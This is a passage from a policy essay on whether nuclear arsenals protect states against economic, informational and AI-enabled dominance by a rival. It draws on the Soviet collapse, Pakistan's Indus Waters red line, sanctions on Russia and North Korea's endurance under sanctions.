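The broadcasts gave people news and let them know that others were unhappy too, which matters if they are waiting for others to act first. But the stations had been on the air since the early 1950s, and the regimes lasted until Gorbachev relaxed censorship and made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue his allies. The Soviet Union responded mainly by jamming the broadcasts, and it stopped jamming them in 1987 and 1988, just before its worst troubles. That timing makes it hard to separate the effect of foreign radio from that of the reforms.

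Covert support for opposition movements is just as hard to assess. In the 1980s the CIA spent roughly $20 million on printing equipment and other supplies for Solidarity, the Polish trade union movement. The aid probably helped Solidarity survive underground after the Polish government imposed martial law. But Polish workers had founded the movement in 1980, before the programme began, and millions had joined it without American money.

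The National Security Archive (2021) concludes that the American government backed Gorbachev and the survival of the Soviet Union throughout 1991 because it feared a bloody break-up, which one official called "Yugoslavia with nuclear weapons". More than 3,000 strategic nuclear weapons were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, argued for encouraging the break-up, but President Bush told Gorbachev in October that "we support the center and you personally". The Americans learned in advance what Yeltsin would say in his October speech and unsuccessfully asked his government to tone it down. In November, talks with Britain's prime minister produced a preliminary pledge of $10 billion in emergency aid, six weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

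The arsenal therefore helped the regime, apart from any threat of retaliation, by giving its main rival a reason to fear its collapse, but this didn't save the regime. The episode also counts against the idea that a much richer rival can decide who governs a nuclear-armed state, because in 1991 the United States did not get the outcome it preferred.

### The nuclear briefcase in August 1991

On 18 August 1991, opponents of reform confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. A team of officers there kept his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for authorising a launch. At 4:32 that afternoon their communications went dead. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004), drawing on a book by the plotters' prosecutors, reports that the KGB, the security service that ran the lines, had cut them. Officials in Moscow were told that a rock slide was responsible. The next day the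 officers flew to Moscow with the terminal, which no longer worked because its memory had been erased.

The plotters do not seem to have gained control of the weapons either. Tsypkin found no evidence that Gennady Yanaev, the vice president who claimed to have replaced Gorbachev, ever received a briefcase. The commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force doubted that the coup would succeed, and reportedly agreed to stop the plotters from sending orders to the nuclear forces. Operators in Moscow switched off the two other briefcases, which belonged to the defence minister and the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseev. Tsypkin counts both men as supporters of the coup, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) printed a correction saying that Moiseev's support was not established. Gorbachev's link came back only after the coup had failed and he had returned to Moscow early on 22 August,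 according to The Moscow Times.

Accounts differ on whether the Soviet Union could have retaliated during those days. The officer in charge of the president's terminal testified that disconnecting it disabled the whole command system, but the head of the commission that supervised the arms industry said that the general staff could still order retaliation without the president. If the second account is right, the arsenal went on protecting the state from a foreign attack while its president was under house arrest. In September, the American senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the weapons throughout. Gorbachev replied "Absolutely", but Nunn was not reassured.

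### What carries over to a state behind in AI

The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* treats the Soviet collapse as a precedent. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China fill their interiors with factories that build more factories, while Russia, which has almost no ability to compete in AI, loses all its influence except what its nuclear weapons provide. A leading state might only have to outgrow such a rival and wait until it became vulnerable to political collapse. The essay predicts that smaller nuclear states would be even easier to disempower, and that China would be much safer because it has its own AI industry.

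The Soviet case shows that a huge arsenal cannot keep a regime in power, or even hold a state together, once enough people inside have stopped supporting it. It is much weaker evidence that being outgrown economically is enough to make a regime lose control. The Soviet government hurt itself by trying to match the military power of a much larger economy. In the earlier example of explosive growth, the leader's economy is six times the size of the laggard's by year 18. If the leader spent 5% of its output on its military, the laggard would have to spend 30% of its own to match it. But a state that needs only enough missiles to retaliate doesn't have to match the leader's spending.

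Soviet citizens also faced shortages in the shops, whereas the lagging country in that example grows richer every year. People may resent falling behind foreigners even as their own living standards rise, but they have less reason to risk their lives in a revolt. North Korea's regime has survived even though the country has been poor for decades.

Russia and China also differ from the Soviet Union in ways that make a break-up less likely. Ethnic Russians were barely half of the Soviet population but are a large majority in Russia today, and the Han are an even larger majority in China. Neither government is likely to combine free speech with restraint in using force, as Gorbachev did. His forces did kill protesters in Tbilisi, Baku and Vilnius, but he never used violence on the scale that might have restored control. When China's leaders faced mass protests in Beijing in 1989, they sent in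 the army and stayed in power. Nuclear weapons had little to do with either their survival or Gorbachev's fall.

The analogy could also understate the pressure a regime would face. Soviet decline took decades, and Western radio could only broadcast the same programme to everyone. A state that leads in AI might put more pressure on a regime in a few years than the United States did in forty.

### Dissidents' AI and the regime's AI

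A foreign model could answer citizens' questions about a local scandal in their own language. It could search leaked contracts and property records for the names of officials' relatives, which takes teams of journalists months. It could also help people organise. In the British petition experiments, chatbots mostly moved people who already supported the cause, so a foreign AI might be better at getting discontented people to act than at turning loyal citizens against their government.

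There is little evidence so far that AI has helped to bring down an authoritarian regime. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, journalists had AI-generated presenters read the news so that the police could not identify and arrest the reporters. This protected the reporters, but it did not dislodge President Nicolás Maduro, who kept the army's support. In Nepal, protests after a ban on social media platforms brought down the prime minister in September 2025, and protesters used Discord, a chat service, to discuss who should replace him. That case shows how fast people can organise online and how badly a ban can backfire, but Nepal was a democracy and the crucial tool was Discord, not AI.

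There is better evidence that AI helps regimes keep control. *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of China by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The technology was years behind today's AI. Surveillance did not prevent the protests against Covid restrictions that spread across Chinese cities in November 2022, but police used phone data and cameras to track down participants. The government also abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks, so it is hard to say how much the policing helped end the protests.

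Amodei expects powerful AI to make autocracies very difficult to overthrow, because their people would have no powerful AI to defend themselves with. He thinks this would be true even if several rival powers had such AI and none could defeat the others. He also fears that propaganda from such AI could keep people loyal under repression that most populations would otherwise rebel against.

But he also argues that defences against AI propaganda will require comparably powerful AI, which seems to leave a lagging regime exposed. Both claims could be true, because the regime and its rival have different tasks. To watch its citizens, a regime only needs better tools than theirs, and it already controls the police, the phone networks and the identity records. Its AI can be two years out of date and still read every message on a domestic app. A foreign government has to reach those citizens through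 networks that the regime can monitor or shut down. The regime is in more danger if its people can get strong models that run on their own computers, because it would then have to search for the models one machine at a time.

China already controls what AI models tell the public. Rules in force since August 2023 require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise society must pass a security assessment. Under a technical standard from February 2024, developers should test their models on at least 2,000 questions. Models must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list, but may refuse no more than 5% of those on a list they should answer. The limit on refusals suggests that the authorities also want the models to be useful.

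These controls are harder to enforce abroad. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained a copy to answer questions that the original avoided, and released it the following month. A Chinese citizen could in principle download and run such a model, but would need suitable hardware and a way around the national internet filter.

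Surveillance is a weaker defence against a split in the elite. In August 1991 the KGB, which was supposed to protect Gorbachev, cut off his telephones, and its chairman was one of the plotters. Amodei observes that AI tools need very few people to operate them. This could free a ruler from depending on thousands of policemen, but it would also give great power to the few people who ran the system. If a smaller state bought the system from the AI leader, some of those people might be foreigners, and the regime would depend on its rival for control of its own population.

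### Official fear of regime change

Russian and Chinese leaders have long said that foreigners are trying to overthrow governments like theirs through "colour revolutions", a name for the mass protests that brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005. In November 2014 President Putin told his security council that Russia must do everything necessary to prevent one at home. Russia and China promised to oppose colour revolutions in a joint statement of February 2022, and that September President Xi warned the leaders of neighbouring countries that outside powers might try to instigate them. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) includes similar concerns about AI, listing "cognitive warfare" and interference in other countries' internal affairs among the technology's risks.

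These statements are weak evidence that foreigners could topple either government, since blaming foreigners also helps discredit domestic critics. They are better evidence of what the leaders fear, or at least of what they want their officials to watch for. Some American proposals give them reason for that fear. Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within, and he suggests that autocracy may become unacceptable as a form of government once powerful AI exists.

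A regime that constantly accuses its rivals of subversion also makes subversion harder to deter, because a rival that expects to be blamed anyway has little reason to hold back. Pakistani officials have nevertheless named internal destabilisation as one of their nuclear red lines.

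## Nuclear threats against economic pressure and subversion

Premise 3 is that nuclear threats do not deter the acts that build non-military dominance. But Pakistan has said that economic harm could bring a nuclear response, and Russia and France have hinted the same. Their rivals have had chances to test these threats.

### Pakistan's four red lines

Pakistan has never published a full nuclear doctrine. The usual source for its red lines is a conversation between two Italian physicists and General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the army division in charge of the nuclear weapons. Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini (2002), in *Nuclear safety, nuclear stability and nuclear strategy in Pakistan*, reported it in January 2002, while the Indian and Pakistani armies faced each other across the border. Kidwai told them that Pakistan would use the weapons only if its existence as a state were at stake, and listed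 four cases:

1. India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory.
2. India destroys a large part of Pakistan's land or air forces.
3. India strangles Pakistan's economy.
4. India destabilises Pakistan politically or stirs up large-scale subversion there.

A footnote gives a naval blockade and the stopping of the Indus River as examples of economic strangling. Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini warn that their quotations convey what people meant but not always their exact words, so it would be a mistake to read much into the word "strangling".

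The physicists Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini asked Kidwai whether these conditions were too broad and vague. He replied that there was no risk of nuclear war as long as both sides decided rationally, because India would stay well away from the threshold. This answer is reasonable for an invasion, because India would know when its tanks crossed the border. It is less convincing for economic strangling, because India has no way of knowing how much pressure is too much. Cotta-Ramusino and Martellini also noticed that nobody discussed what Indian retaliation would do to Pakistan. That retaliation is the main reason to doubt that Pakistan would carry out the threat.

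They thought Pakistan would probably build more varied weapons to make its threats more believable, and that this would make nuclear use in a crisis more likely. Pakistan did so for the territorial red line. In 2011 it tested the Nasr, a short-range missile meant for use against invading Indian troops. It has built nothing comparable for the economic red line, and it is hard to imagine what such a weapon would be.

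By Pakistan's own account, its red line on destabilisation has not stopped India from sponsoring subversion inside the country. Pakistan has accused India for years of arming separatists in the province of Balochistan, which India denies. After militants hijacked a train there in March 2025, Pakistan's army blamed India, and in May the government started calling such groups "Fitna al-Hindustan", which roughly means India's sedition. But Pakistan has not threatened nuclear retaliation for the alleged subversion. Pakistani officials may privately doubt the accusation, or they may think the insurgency is far too small to endanger the state. Either way, the red line leaves room for a great deal of subversion.

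Most of Pakistan's economic troubles don't come from India either. In early 2023 its foreign exchange reserves fell below $3 billion, enough for less than a month of imports, mainly because of debt, floods and its own policies. The Stimson Center compares Pakistan to the Soviet Union, whose huge arsenal did not help with its economic and social weaknesses. India banned imports from Pakistan in May 2025, but the ban had little effect because the two countries already traded so little. Water is the exception, because India lies upstream and Pakistan has no other supplier.

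### The Indus Waters Treaty

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divides six rivers between India and Pakistan. It gives India the three eastern rivers, which carry about 33 million acre-feet of water a year, according to ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. It gives Pakistan most of the water in the three western rivers, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, which carry about 135 million acre-feet. India may build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers, but the treaty tightly limits how much water they can hold back.

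On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. The next day India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty. The Indian government said the suspension would last until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up its support for cross-border terrorism, according to Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026). India suspended the treaty without using force and attached a political demand, so this is probably the closest precedent among nuclear-armed rivals for an AI leader that withholds something vital until its rival changes policy.

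Pakistan's National Security Committee answered on 24 April, in a statement from Pakistan's Press Information Department, that it would treat any attempt to stop or divert Pakistan's water as an "Act of War" and respond "with full force across the complete spectrum of National Power". The Wire, an Indian news site, read this as a pointed reference to nuclear weapons. That is a natural reading, but the phrase also covers the air force and the diplomatic service. Pakistan's first steps were modest, closing its airspace to Indian airlines and suspending trade.

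The wording also left Pakistan free to decide later what would count as a violation. The warning was mainly about stopping or diverting water, which India had not done. But it also covered the "usurpation" of a downstream country's rights, and India had arguably usurped those rights just by suspending the treaty.

India and Pakistan went to war two weeks later, but over the killings at Pahalgam. On 7 May India bombed what it described as militant camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, and the two sides exchanged air, missile and drone attacks for four days until a ceasefire on 10 May. Prime Minister Narendra Modi then said that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and that water and blood could not flow together. India did not restore the treaty after the ceasefire. The fighting shows that Pakistan's arsenal didn't stop India from striking Pakistani territory, but it is weak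 evidence about the water threat, because Pakistan was responding to bombs.

India has used its new freedom in small ways. In early May 2025 it flushed silt from the reservoirs behind two dams on the Chenab at a time of year when the treaty would have prohibited it, and Pakistani officials complained of sudden changes in the river. It stopped exchanging data through the treaty's joint commission, though it did pass on flood warnings through its diplomats that August. The government is also pushing ahead with hydroelectric projects. *Centre's Green Panel Gives Nod to Dulhasti Hydel Power Project* (Outlook Business) lists eight besides Dulhasti, and reports that the panel reviewing Dulhasti noted that the treaty was suspended. *India's Chenab Push Explained* (Vatsa, 2026) reports that India had sped up its projects in the Chenab basin by July 2026.

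None of this has given India much more water. Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026) explains that India can use little more of the western rivers' water until it has reservoirs to store it, and Vatsa (2026), in *India-Pakistan Water Row*, says large-scale storage or diversion is years away. Storing a tenth of the rivers' annual flow, or 13.5 million acre-feet, would take nearly twice the capacity of the Bhakra dam, one of the largest in India.

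The project that has most alarmed Pakistan is a planned 8.7-kilometre tunnel, described in Daily Excelsior's *Govt clears work on two major infra projects over Chenab*, that would carry water from the Chandra, which feeds the Chenab, into the Beas, one of India's rivers. Bhatia (2026), an Indian brigadier, writes that Pakistan fears the precedent of moving water from its rivers into India's, though it does not expect the tunnel to dry up the Chenab. The state company NHPC invited bids for the tunnel on 20 May 2026 and withdrew the invitation three days later. Pakistan's threats may not explain the withdrawal, because the project also lacked the environmental and forest clearances that Indian law requires, according to *Chenab-Beas Link Tunnel* (2026) by SANDRP, a group that monitors Indian dams.

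Pakistan has repeated its warning several times. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif invoked the April decisions again after the fighting, according to The Express Tribune's *PM Shehbaz orders united response against India's IWT water violation* (2025). In June 2026, Geo News' *'Act of war'* (2026) reported a similar warning from the Foreign Office, in reply to a statement by India's water minister. Eleven days later the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said Pakistan could go to war if it believed its water was under threat (The New Indian Express' *We will go to war* (2026)). In September Sharif told the UN General Assembly that Pakistan would regard any Indian attempt to block or divert its share of the water as an act of war, according to a UN News report carried by Global Issues (2026).

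India has not softened its position. Sen (2026) reports in *'We'll Cut Off Hands'* that India plans to use its full share of the Indus waters within 18 to 24 months, although "its share" might mean only the water that the treaty already gives it. On 31 August 2026 a court of arbitration in The Hague ruled that the treaty remains in force. It also barred India from pouring concrete above certain levels at the Ratle dam until 90 days after an expert rules on the design, which is expected in July 2027 (Ahmed and Saaliq, *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan*, 2026). India rejected the court's decision. Pakistan was still protesting at the United Nations in November (Dunya News, *Pakistan rejects India's weaponization of water*, 2026).

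### Did the threat work?

Whether Pakistan's threat worked depends on the aim. Pakistan promised war if India diverted the rivers, and India has not diverted them, so the threat arguably worked. It arguably failed to restore the treaty, which is still suspended after nineteen months. But restoring the treaty would mean compelling India to reverse a step it had already taken, and Pakistan never clearly promised war if India refused.

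But so far the absence of diversion is very weak evidence that the threat deters India. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it does. The chance of seeing no large diversion by now was perhaps 99% if the threat deters India, and still something like 95% if it doesn't, because India has nowhere to put the water. The observer's confidence in the threat should therefore rise only to about 51%. The same observation in 2036 would be stronger evidence. If an undeterred India had a 60% chance of building a large diversion by then, and a deterred India only 5%, a decade without one should raise the observer's confidence to about 70%.

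Even then, India would have other reasons to hold back. Reservoirs in the Himalayas are expensive and flood Indian valleys. India is also downstream of China on the Indus and the Brahmaputra, so it may not want to set a precedent that upstream countries can do as they like.

Better evidence would come from what India does with the options it already has. Its existing dams can hold back the Chenab for a few days and then release it, which could hurt Pakistani farmers in the sowing season. If India regularly passed up chances to do this during disputes, engineering limits could not explain its restraint. It would also suggest that deterrence was working if India built expensive new dams on the western rivers but left out storage that would have been cheap to include, or if it paused work after Pakistani warnings and resumed when Pakistan was busy elsewhere. The timing so far suggests that warnings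 have not slowed construction, since Vatsa described the Chenab projects as speeding up in the month after the warnings of June 2026. But Pakistan did not threaten war over the building of hydroelectric plants. Records of the Indian cabinet's discussions would be the best evidence, but historians may not see them for decades.

The tunnel shows why Pakistan worries about precedents. Suppose losing all the water of the western rivers would do Pakistan 900 units of harm, on the scale where a nuclear war does 1,000. If a tunnel took one million of the 135 million acre-feet a year, and the harm were proportional, Pakistan would lose about 7 units and should accept at most a 0.7% risk of war to prevent it. Now suppose Pakistani leaders believe that accepting the tunnel would make the loss of all the remaining water 5 percentage points more likely. That adds about 45 units of expected harm, so they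 should accept a risk of up to just over 5%. The belief might be wrong, but it makes the threat more credible, and treating a small loss as a precedent is a common answer to salami tactics. India would gain fairly little from the water, so even a small risk of war might deter it.

Pakistan could also enforce its red line with conventional weapons. Asif said in May 2025 that Pakistan would strike any structure India built to divert the water. That August the army chief, Asim Munir, reportedly told guests at a dinner in Florida that Pakistan would wait for India to build a dam and then destroy it with ten missiles. This threat is much more credible than a nuclear one, because the strike would remove the cause of the harm and leave India to decide whether to escalate further. Pakistan's nuclear arsenal would help by discouraging India from retaliating heavily. Pakistan would have to strike before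 the reservoir filled, because destroying a full dam would send the flood downstream into Pakistan. This gives both countries a fairly clear deadline.

If the threat over the Indus deters diversion, it probably works as a threat of conventional war that might become nuclear. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance", and it suits a dispute between neighbours who have already fought several wars.

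### Sanctions on Russia

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and its allies announced that they would stop Russia's central bank from using its foreign reserves. The next day President Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert, citing aggressive statements by NATO leaders and what he called illegitimate sanctions. This is probably the most direct link any government has made between its nuclear forces and economic pressure.

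Western governments went ahead with the sanctions, freezing about $300 billion, roughly half of Russia's reserves, and cutting several large banks off from the main international payment messaging system. On 5 March Putin said that the sanctions were "akin to a declaration of war", but added that it had not come to that. When the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, spoke of waging "total economic and financial war" on Russia, the former president Dmitry Medvedev replied that economic wars had often turned into real ones. Le Maire withdrew the word "war" the same day, but France kept the sanctions. North Korea called United Nations sanctions an act of war in 2017, and that did not get them lifted either.

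In the same weeks, President Biden refused to send American troops to fight in Ukraine because he thought a direct clash with Russia would mean a third world war. The nuclear danger held Western leaders back from a military act but not from an economic one, even though they faced the same adversary, arsenal and alert in both cases. This is good evidence for premise 3. It isn't conclusive, because Putin never explicitly threatened a nuclear response to a particular sanction, so the West did not have to defy such a threat.

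Russia's formal nuclear doctrine does not make economic pressure a ground for nuclear use. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack if the existence of the state was in jeopardy. The version that Putin approved in November 2024 requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. That threat must still come from aggression with conventional weapons, even if "sovereignty" could be stretched to cover foreign control of who governs. The doctrine also lists dangers that the arsenal is meant to counter. Sanctions are not among them, though the list does include attempts to isolate part of Russia by blocking vital transport links, which could describe a blockade of Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania.

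Sanctions have hurt Russia's economy without giving anyone else control of its decisions. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the economy to shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by 1% to 2%, then grew by about 4% in each of the next two years, largely because of military spending. Russia still bought Western chips and machine tools through third countries, at higher prices, and replaced many others with Chinese goods. The strain became more visible later. The central bank raised its main interest rate to 21% in October 2024, and growth fell to about 1% in 2025, but Russia continued the war. Since the harm never came close to threatening the state's survival, Russia had no reason to risk a nuclear war over it. A sanction that could topple the government would be a harder test of whether nuclear threats deter economic pressure, but Russia has not faced one.

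Russia's threats may have had more effect on what happened to the frozen money. In 2025 the European Union considered using around €210 billion of it, most of it held at the Belgian financial company Euroclear, to fund a loan to Ukraine. In early December Medvedev wrote that Russia might treat this as grounds for war, and the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, said Moscow had threatened lasting consequences for Belgium and for him personally. That month EU leaders agreed to keep the money frozen indefinitely, but they raised €90 billion for Ukraine through EU borrowing instead of using it.

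Fear of Russia may have played some part in this. But De Wever's main objection was that Belgium might have to repay the entire sum if Russia won in court, and other governments worried about frightening investors away from the euro. In both this dispute and the one over the Indus, the stronger side has taken the step it could easily reverse, freezing money or suspending a treaty, but not the one that would be hard to undo. In both, it also had good reasons for holding back that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

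### French and American declarations

Chirac (2006), in *'[O]ur concept for the use of nuclear weapons remains unchanged'*, a speech given as French president at the country's nuclear submarine base, is often cited for linking the supply of goods to nuclear deterrence. French doctrine threatens nuclear retaliation to protect the country's "vital interests" and deliberately keeps their limits uncertain. Chirac put territory, population and the free exercise of sovereignty at their core. He gave "strategic supplies" and the defence of allies as examples of other interests that France must protect. If someone threatened these through aggression or blackmail, the president would judge how serious the threat was and might conclude that vital interests were at stake.

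The speech is therefore more cautious than its reputation suggests. The Arms Control Association reported that vital interests "now include" strategic supplies, but Chirac said only that they could, if a president so decided. French experts disagreed about what he had in mind. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Dominique Moïsi took strategic supplies to mean oil and thought Chirac was clearly referring to Iran, while Bruno Tertrais pointed out that officials prepare such speeches months ahead, so the speeches can't be tied directly to current events. Nicolas Sarkozy did not repeat the phrase in his own main speech on deterrence in 2008.

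Chirac's reference to blackmail is the most relevant to AI dominance. A supplier that used France's dependence on its AI to dictate French policy would arguably be attacking the free exercise of sovereignty, which Chirac placed at the core of vital interests. But the threat has never been tested in this way. When France suddenly lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, its government responded with public investment. Chirac named no specific act or deadline, so a supplier can infer little more from his words than that a limit might exist.

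The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might consider nuclear use after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", a narrower category than it sounds, including attacks on civilians, infrastructure and nuclear command systems. Commentators took this to cover a devastating cyberattack, such as one that shut down the power grid for weeks. Officials denied that they had lowered the threshold for nuclear use. The Biden administration's 2022 review kept a similar idea, saying that nuclear weapons also deter a narrow range of other "high consequence, strategic-level attacks".

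Both reviews classify acts by their effects, so a cyberattack that kills thousands may count as an attack even though nobody fires a shot. Neither suggests that an export ban, a takeover bid or a propaganda campaign could count. American officials had recent experience of all three kinds of pressure when they wrote the 2018 review, including Russia's interference in the 2016 election, but they still described a danger much like war.

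### The legal position

International law also separates economic pressure from attack. The United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force and allows self-defence after an armed attack. When governments drafted it in 1945, Brazil proposed extending the ban to economic measures, but the other governments voted the proposal down. A definition of aggression that the General Assembly adopted in 1974 includes a naval blockade but not a trade embargo. Of Kidwai's two examples of economic strangling, a blockade would therefore give Pakistan a right to use force, but most lawyers would say that diverting a river would not.

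Subversion is illegal more often than economic pressure, but it too usually falls short of an armed attack. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice ruled that states may not use coercion to interfere with another state's choice of political system. It found that the United States had unlawfully used force by arming and training Nicaraguan rebels. But it did not regard supplying rebels with weapons as an armed attack, and it did not consider the American trade embargo unlawful intervention.

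The same court said in a 1996 opinion that using nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war. But it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence in which "the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and it passed on the president's casting vote. The court also said that if a use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too.

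The court's words about survival don't permit a government to threaten nuclear war over economic ruin. The court was talking about survival in the course of self-defence, which requires an armed attack. A state whose economy or regime was collapsing under foreign pressure probably could not claim self-defence. Leaders who feared for their survival might ignore the law, so the threat could still be credible. But the state making it would look like the aggressor, which could drive away the allies and trading partners it needed to make up its losses.

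### A red line against AI dominance

Pakistan's threat over water is more believable than its threat over subversion or anything Russia has said about sanctions. Pakistan can't replace the water, and a large diversion would require a structure that satellites can photograph years before it is finished. Pakistan could destroy that structure with conventional weapons, and the two armies already face each other across a disputed border, so a strike could plausibly escalate. India can also comply without losing much, by leaving the rivers as they are.

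A state that depended on a rival's AI could copy some of this. It might announce that it would treat a withdrawal of the models running its hospitals, payments and power grid as an attack if the supplier combined it with a demand about who governs. Such a cut-off would be as easy to recognise as a dam. If it was likely to kill people, the state's threat would resemble the American one of 2018.

Enforcing this red line would be much harder than enforcing Pakistan's. Pakistan could restore the river's flow by destroying a dam, but a strike on the leader's datacentres wouldn't give the hospitals their models back. It could only set back the leader's AI or punish the leader. The datacentres would also probably be on the leader's own territory, far from any border where a small clash might break out. The threatening state would therefore have to start with an option closer to nuclear use, where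 threats over economic harm have been least convincing.

The two cases also differ in timing, because a reservoir takes India years to build, which gives Pakistan time to warn, negotiate and go to court, whereas a supplier can switch off a model in an afternoon. The suddenness makes the act clear, but it leaves the victim no construction site to threaten beforehand, so the victim would have to compel the supplier to restore the service. A state could draw the red line earlier, such as on the day foreign models take over its payment system, but at that point it could refuse to install them.

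A country can also replace an AI supplier more easily than Pakistan can replace the Chenab River. It can keep an older model on its own computers, pay a second supplier, or retain staff who know how to run a hospital without AI. These precautions cost money and reduce performance, but a war would be far worse. A rival would find it hard to believe that a government would risk its cities over a dependence it could have reduced for a few billion euros. The threat would become more believable if AI grew so essential, and the leader so far ahead, that no tolerable substitute remained.

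Even a believable red line of this kind would cover only the crudest uses of a supplier's power. India suspended the treaty without diverting the water, and European governments froze Russia's money without taking it. An AI leader could likewise stop short of a full cut-off and leave the target to work out what would improve relations.

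## What an arsenal still protects when it cannot deter

Premise 4 is that a nuclear arsenal gives no protection against non-military dominance once deterrence has failed. The strongest reply is that although nuclear threats won't stop market capture or propaganda, a nuclear-armed state doesn't need to stop them. The state can nationalise foreign-owned factories, block foreign AI assistants, stop paying its debts and ignore the rival's demands. If the rival is afraid to send an army to reverse these decisions, it has to rely on other penalties, which the state may be able to bear.

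### Refusal before and after the bomb

Powerful states used to protect their commercial interests with warships. In 1839 China confiscated and destroyed opium belonging to British merchants. Britain sent a fleet, and the treaty that ended the war made China pay for the opium and open five ports to trade. In 1902 British, German and Italian ships blockaded Venezuela after it stopped paying its foreign creditors. When Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal company in 1956, Britain and France invaded.

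Nuclear-armed states now do similar things without being invaded. China blocks Google and Facebook, and no country has used military force to make it stop. Russia seized the local businesses of the French food company Danone and the Danish brewer Carlsberg in 2023, and neither France nor Denmark threatened force.

Nuclear weapons may explain little of this restraint, because governments have mostly stopped using force to protect investments anywhere. In 1907 many of them agreed not to collect debts by force unless the debtor refused arbitration. When Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, defaulted on nearly $100 billion in 2001, its creditors went to court.

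But states without nuclear weapons can't count on this restraint. More than twelve years of sanctions failed to remove Saddam Hussein from power in Iraq, but an American-led invasion did so in three weeks. In January 2026 American forces seized President Maduro in Caracas after years of sanctions failed to remove him. The official grounds were drug charges, but President Trump had also demanded the return of oil assets that he said Venezuela had stolen. An arsenal makes moving from sanctions to military force much more dangerous for the stronger side.

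The price of refusing a demand can be split into two parts:

price of refusal = harm from doing without + (chance of attack × harm from attack)

Suppose a rival makes a demand that would take away a state's autonomy, a loss of 100 units on the earlier scale. The state would lose 20 by doing without the rival's goods and AI, and 300 if it were invaded. If it has no arsenal and faces a 30% chance of invasion, its expected loss from refusing is 20 + 90 = 110, so giving in is slightly better. An arsenal might cut the chance of attack to 2%, though an attack could now mean nuclear war, a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from refusing would then be 20 + 20 = 40, and the state should refuse.

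If an arsenal can make this difference, premise 4 is false as stated. But the arsenal reduces only the second part of the harm, not the part that comes from doing without.

### Winter-Levy and Lalwani's answer

Winter-Levy and Lalwani had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI is unlikely to let one state dominate another while nuclear deterrence lasts. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host asked whether a state with superintelligent AI could get around that deterrence by coercing its nuclear-armed rivals through economic or informational channels. Winter-Levy replied that new technologies might "route around nuclear weapons", but he expected that the ability to devastate an adversary's cities would still limit what that adversary could do.

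His main example was North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over it, but they can do little to coerce it on issues it cares about. He called the record of sanctions, information operations and cyber operations against nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously".

Limiting the claim to issues a state cares about makes it more plausible but also harder to test, because whenever a nuclear-armed state gives way, one can say that it didn't care enough. To test the claim fairly, one has to judge the stakes before looking at the outcome. Few governments would regard their own survival, or the weapons they think it depends on, as a minor issue, so North Korea is a reasonable case to start with.

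### North Korea under sanctions

North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017. The UN Security Council responded with increasingly severe sanctions to make it give up the weapons. By the end of 2017, these banned about nine tenths of the country's previous exports and capped its imports of refined oil. In February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the main nuclear complex in return for relief from most of the sanctions, but President Trump refused. North Korea kept its arsenal and in 2022 passed a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible.

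North Korea's economy has recovered from the worst of the pressure. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that output is now above its level in 2017, when the sanctions tightened. The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, estimates that output grew by 3.5% in 2025, to $26.6 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025* (2026). That makes the American and South Korean economies together about 1,200 times the size of North Korea's, so Winter-Levy's comparison is fair. North Korea has traded troops and munitions to Russia for money, food and energy. Because another nuclear power helped it evade the pressure, its recovery is weaker evidence about whether a nuclear state can withstand such pressure alone.

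North Korea has also shown how far a state can close itself off. It shut its borders when Covid appeared in January 2020, and its trade with China fell by about 80% that year. The economy shrank for three years in a row, by 4.5% in the first. Passenger trains from Beijing did not return until March 2026, according to the South Korean news site NewsTomato (2026). Few governments would choose to cut their trade so sharply, but the regime showed no serious sign of falling.

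The regime controls information just as strictly. Most North Koreans can use only a domestic computer network, and radios come fixed to state stations. Under a law passed in December 2020, people can be sentenced to up to 15 years of forced labour for watching South Korean films and to death for distributing them. People still smuggle them in, which suggests that demand is strong and that even this regime can't keep the films out completely.

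North Korea's regime worries enough about foreign broadcasts to threaten war over them. In August 2015, after mines maimed two of its soldiers, South Korea began playing news and pop music across the border through loudspeakers. North Korea gave it 48 hours to stop or face military action. South Korea stopped only after the North expressed regret over the injuries, and it turned the loudspeakers back on after the North's next nuclear test in January 2016. The threat achieved a short pause at most. It was also mainly a threat to fire artillery at visible equipment, and an AI assistant on a smuggled phone would offer no such target.

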